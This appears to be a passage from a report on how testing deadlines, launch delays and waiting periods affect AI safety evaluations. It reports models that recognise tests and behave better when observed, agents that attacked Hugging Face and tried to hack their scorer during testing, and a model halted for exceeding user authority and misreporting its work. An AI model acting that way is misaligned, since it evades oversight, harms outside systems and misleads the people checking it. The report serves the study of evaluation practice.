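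Guessing would give 50% in the first column. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at recognizing tests but the least likely to mention one without being asked. A tester who relied on the model's remarks would have underestimated how well it recognized tests.

Recognizing tests weakens the results less if the recognition is random. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, and recognizes 45.5% of them at random. The other 54.5% would still be informative, so testers would need a little less than twice as many trials to get the same amount of information. But if the model always recognizes a certain kind of scenario, testers would learn nothing about how it behaves elsewhere by repeating that scenario. Apollo's decision to stop makes more sense if it suspected the second problem.

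Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing a test in Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated some of its evaluations. The results suggested that recognizing tests had made the model behave modestly better. Anthropic believed that, even with much less awareness of being tested, the model would have behaved only slightly worse than it had measured. Outsiders who can only send prompts could not run this experiment even with more time, because it requires access to the model's internal workings.

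### Harm during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had directed the attack. Axios reported that it happened during safety testing, before any launch. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to hack the program scoring their work.

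In most of the earlier cases, testing came too late or ended too soon, and the harm followed the launch. Here the harm came from the test itself, so a longer testing period could have made things worse by giving the agents more time to act. Stronger isolation from the internet would have been a better precaution. But Chan doubted that isolation, monitoring or earlier testing would be enough in the long run, because it is hard for people to securely contain something much smarter than they are.

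METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had warned 18 months earlier that companies should not treat a model as completely safe just because they have not released it.

### Launches and training put off

AI companies sometimes resisted the pressure to launch. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), and gave selected organizations access so that they could secure their software. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay published around the end of June, dates the model's first internal use to February 24 and notes that the public still lacked access four months later. The US government delayed other models, using export controls to hold back Claude Fable and restricting the release of GPT-5.6.

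In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns about whether it stayed within the scope and authority users had given it, and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Experts welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), a collection of comments for journalists. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what the first concern meant. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, said the public information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

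Barez also warned against training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem while leaving the cause in place. A company therefore needs evidence that the improvement extends beyond that test. Halting a rollout gives the company time to look for the cause but does not ensure that it will look.

Anthropic went further by delaying the training of a model. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Ball reports that one of Amodei's two reasons was the attack on Hugging Face. The other was that AI companies, including Anthropic, had begun using AI to improve the next generation of AI.

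On November 30 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main purpose was to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. The summer's events influenced his general argument for going slower, but he did not present this delay as a response to them.

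These decisions show that AI launch dates can move, as the date for new medical codes did. They do not show how often companies resist the pressure, because companies have more reason to publicize a launch they delayed for safety than one they rushed.

A delay before training helps with different work than a delay before launch. Developers can use six extra weeks before training to improve security, which must be in place before there is a model to steal. Those weeks don't lengthen the final testing window unless the launch date moves back by the same amount.

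### When only the public has to wait

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying only the public release may do more harm than good. During the delay, a company's staff can use the unreleased model to build a more capable one. If the first model is misaligned, its successor may be too, and by the time anyone tests the successor for public release, it may be too late to intervene. Meanwhile, the public, outside researchers and most governments know less about what AI can do.

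The essay tentatively recommends that companies not delay a public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. It concedes that holding back a model probably reduces misuse by criminals in the short term, and that releasing it lets rivals use it for their own AI research. The author also thought that Claude Mythos posed little risk of a global catastrophe and that Anthropic should probably have released it soon after training. Anthropic was concerned about hacking, which can do harm without causing a global catastrophe, so the two views are less opposed than they seem.

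The objection matters for the quality of safety work because delaying a launch allows more time for only some of the tests. Staff who build filters against misuse by customers have longer to finish. Staff who check whether the model is safe for the company's own researchers get no extra time, because they have to finish before internal use begins, which for Claude Mythos was February 24.

Some laws also focus on the launch. According to the same essay, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report with risk assessments before they release a frontier model (one of the most capable). New York's RAISE Act will impose the same requirements from the start of 2027. Companies can comply either by postponing a launch or by rushing to finish the report just before it.

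### A minimum wait before internal use

A direct answer to the objection is to make the company's own staff wait too. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor, then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a minimum number of days has passed. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, so it would change if the weights did. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving many agents or very long tasks, take longer to appear.

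This would change the usual effect of a late project. In the 20-week plan from the first section, building takes four weeks longer than expected. With a fixed launch date, the testing absorbs the delay. With a minimum wait of six weeks, the launch moves instead:

| Stage | Planned weeks | Fixed launch date | Minimum six-week wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Building | 10 | 14 | 14 |
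| Testing | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 24 |

The rule gives a company time to test but doesn't ensure that it tests well. A company could do nothing for the first week of a ten-day wait and rush its tests in the last three days. It could also run tests that had become too easy for its model. An auditor who only records hashes and dates would not notice either problem.

The waiting rule could also affect repairs. Suppose testers find a serious fault on the eighth day of a ten-day wait. If the developer retrains the model, its weights change and the new version has to wait another ten days, but if the developer adds a filter around the model, the weights stay the same and staff can start using it two days later. The rule would prevent a company from rushing a retrained model into use untested, which can let a bad fix go unnoticed. But it would also make shallow fixes more attractive, especially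 if the wait were 90 days instead of ten. An auditor could reduce this problem by requiring evidence that a repair removed the cause of the fault.

annawang considered making the developer stop training during the wait and rejected the idea. Developers would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and they could make up for lost progress afterward by training faster.

Amodei proposed a narrower wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay in which he disclosed the training delay. A law would bar companies, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, from using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Until such a law exists, Anthropic will observe a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström quotes the relevant passages in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

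Fourteen days contain ten business days, half the number in the European Code's example. Anthropic's promise also covers only research on future capabilities. The company could still sell the model or use it for other work during those two weeks, so outside testers could still get only three working days before a launch. But the company gives up less by letting testers have the model while its own researchers are waiting.

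Critics have mostly asked how much these waits would slow AI down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives median estimates from the group's model of AI progress:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
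| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Under the same model, Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Amodei was thinking of Anthropic's position relative to its competitors and Lifland was estimating the effect on AI progress.

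In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. These delays are short because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström reached 84 days for the 14-day wait by assuming six more generations of models and no progress during each wait, and he considered even an 84-day delay far too short. Gould and Bostock used the same AI Futures Project model as Lifland, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

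These estimates don't measure the quality of testing. A 60-day wait would give testers up to 60 days with each new model, whether it delayed superintelligence by four months or by one. Even if the wait did little to slow AI, it could improve safety work if the testers had good access and tests that still worked.

### Testing while the model is still training

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. Axios reports that he and some other evaluators want outsiders to test models during training instead of just before a launch.

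Testing during training would also reduce the deadline effect. Testing would no longer be the last stage of the project, so a delay in building would not come entirely out of the time for testing. If testers found a fault halfway through training, the developer would have time to repair it thoroughly. Apollo, for example, could have learned sooner that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized its tests, and would have had time to design new ones.

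The drawback of testing before training ends is that the model keeps changing. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that some were better at biology and others at hacking or working on their own. It counted the highest score any checkpoint achieved, which is a sensible precaution when testing for dangerous abilities. This would not work as well for a tendency such as sycophancy, which a late change in training can introduce after every earlier checkpoint has passed. A developer would still need a final test, though it could be shorter if earlier tests had already covered most of what needed checking.

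Early testing also needs outside evaluators in place when training starts. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, independent testers with roughly the same access as employees. He wants a law to require them at every leading AI company, along with risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. Evaluators who work there all year would not spend the first days of each testing window setting up. They could also see how the company uses its models internally, which METR could not check from outside.
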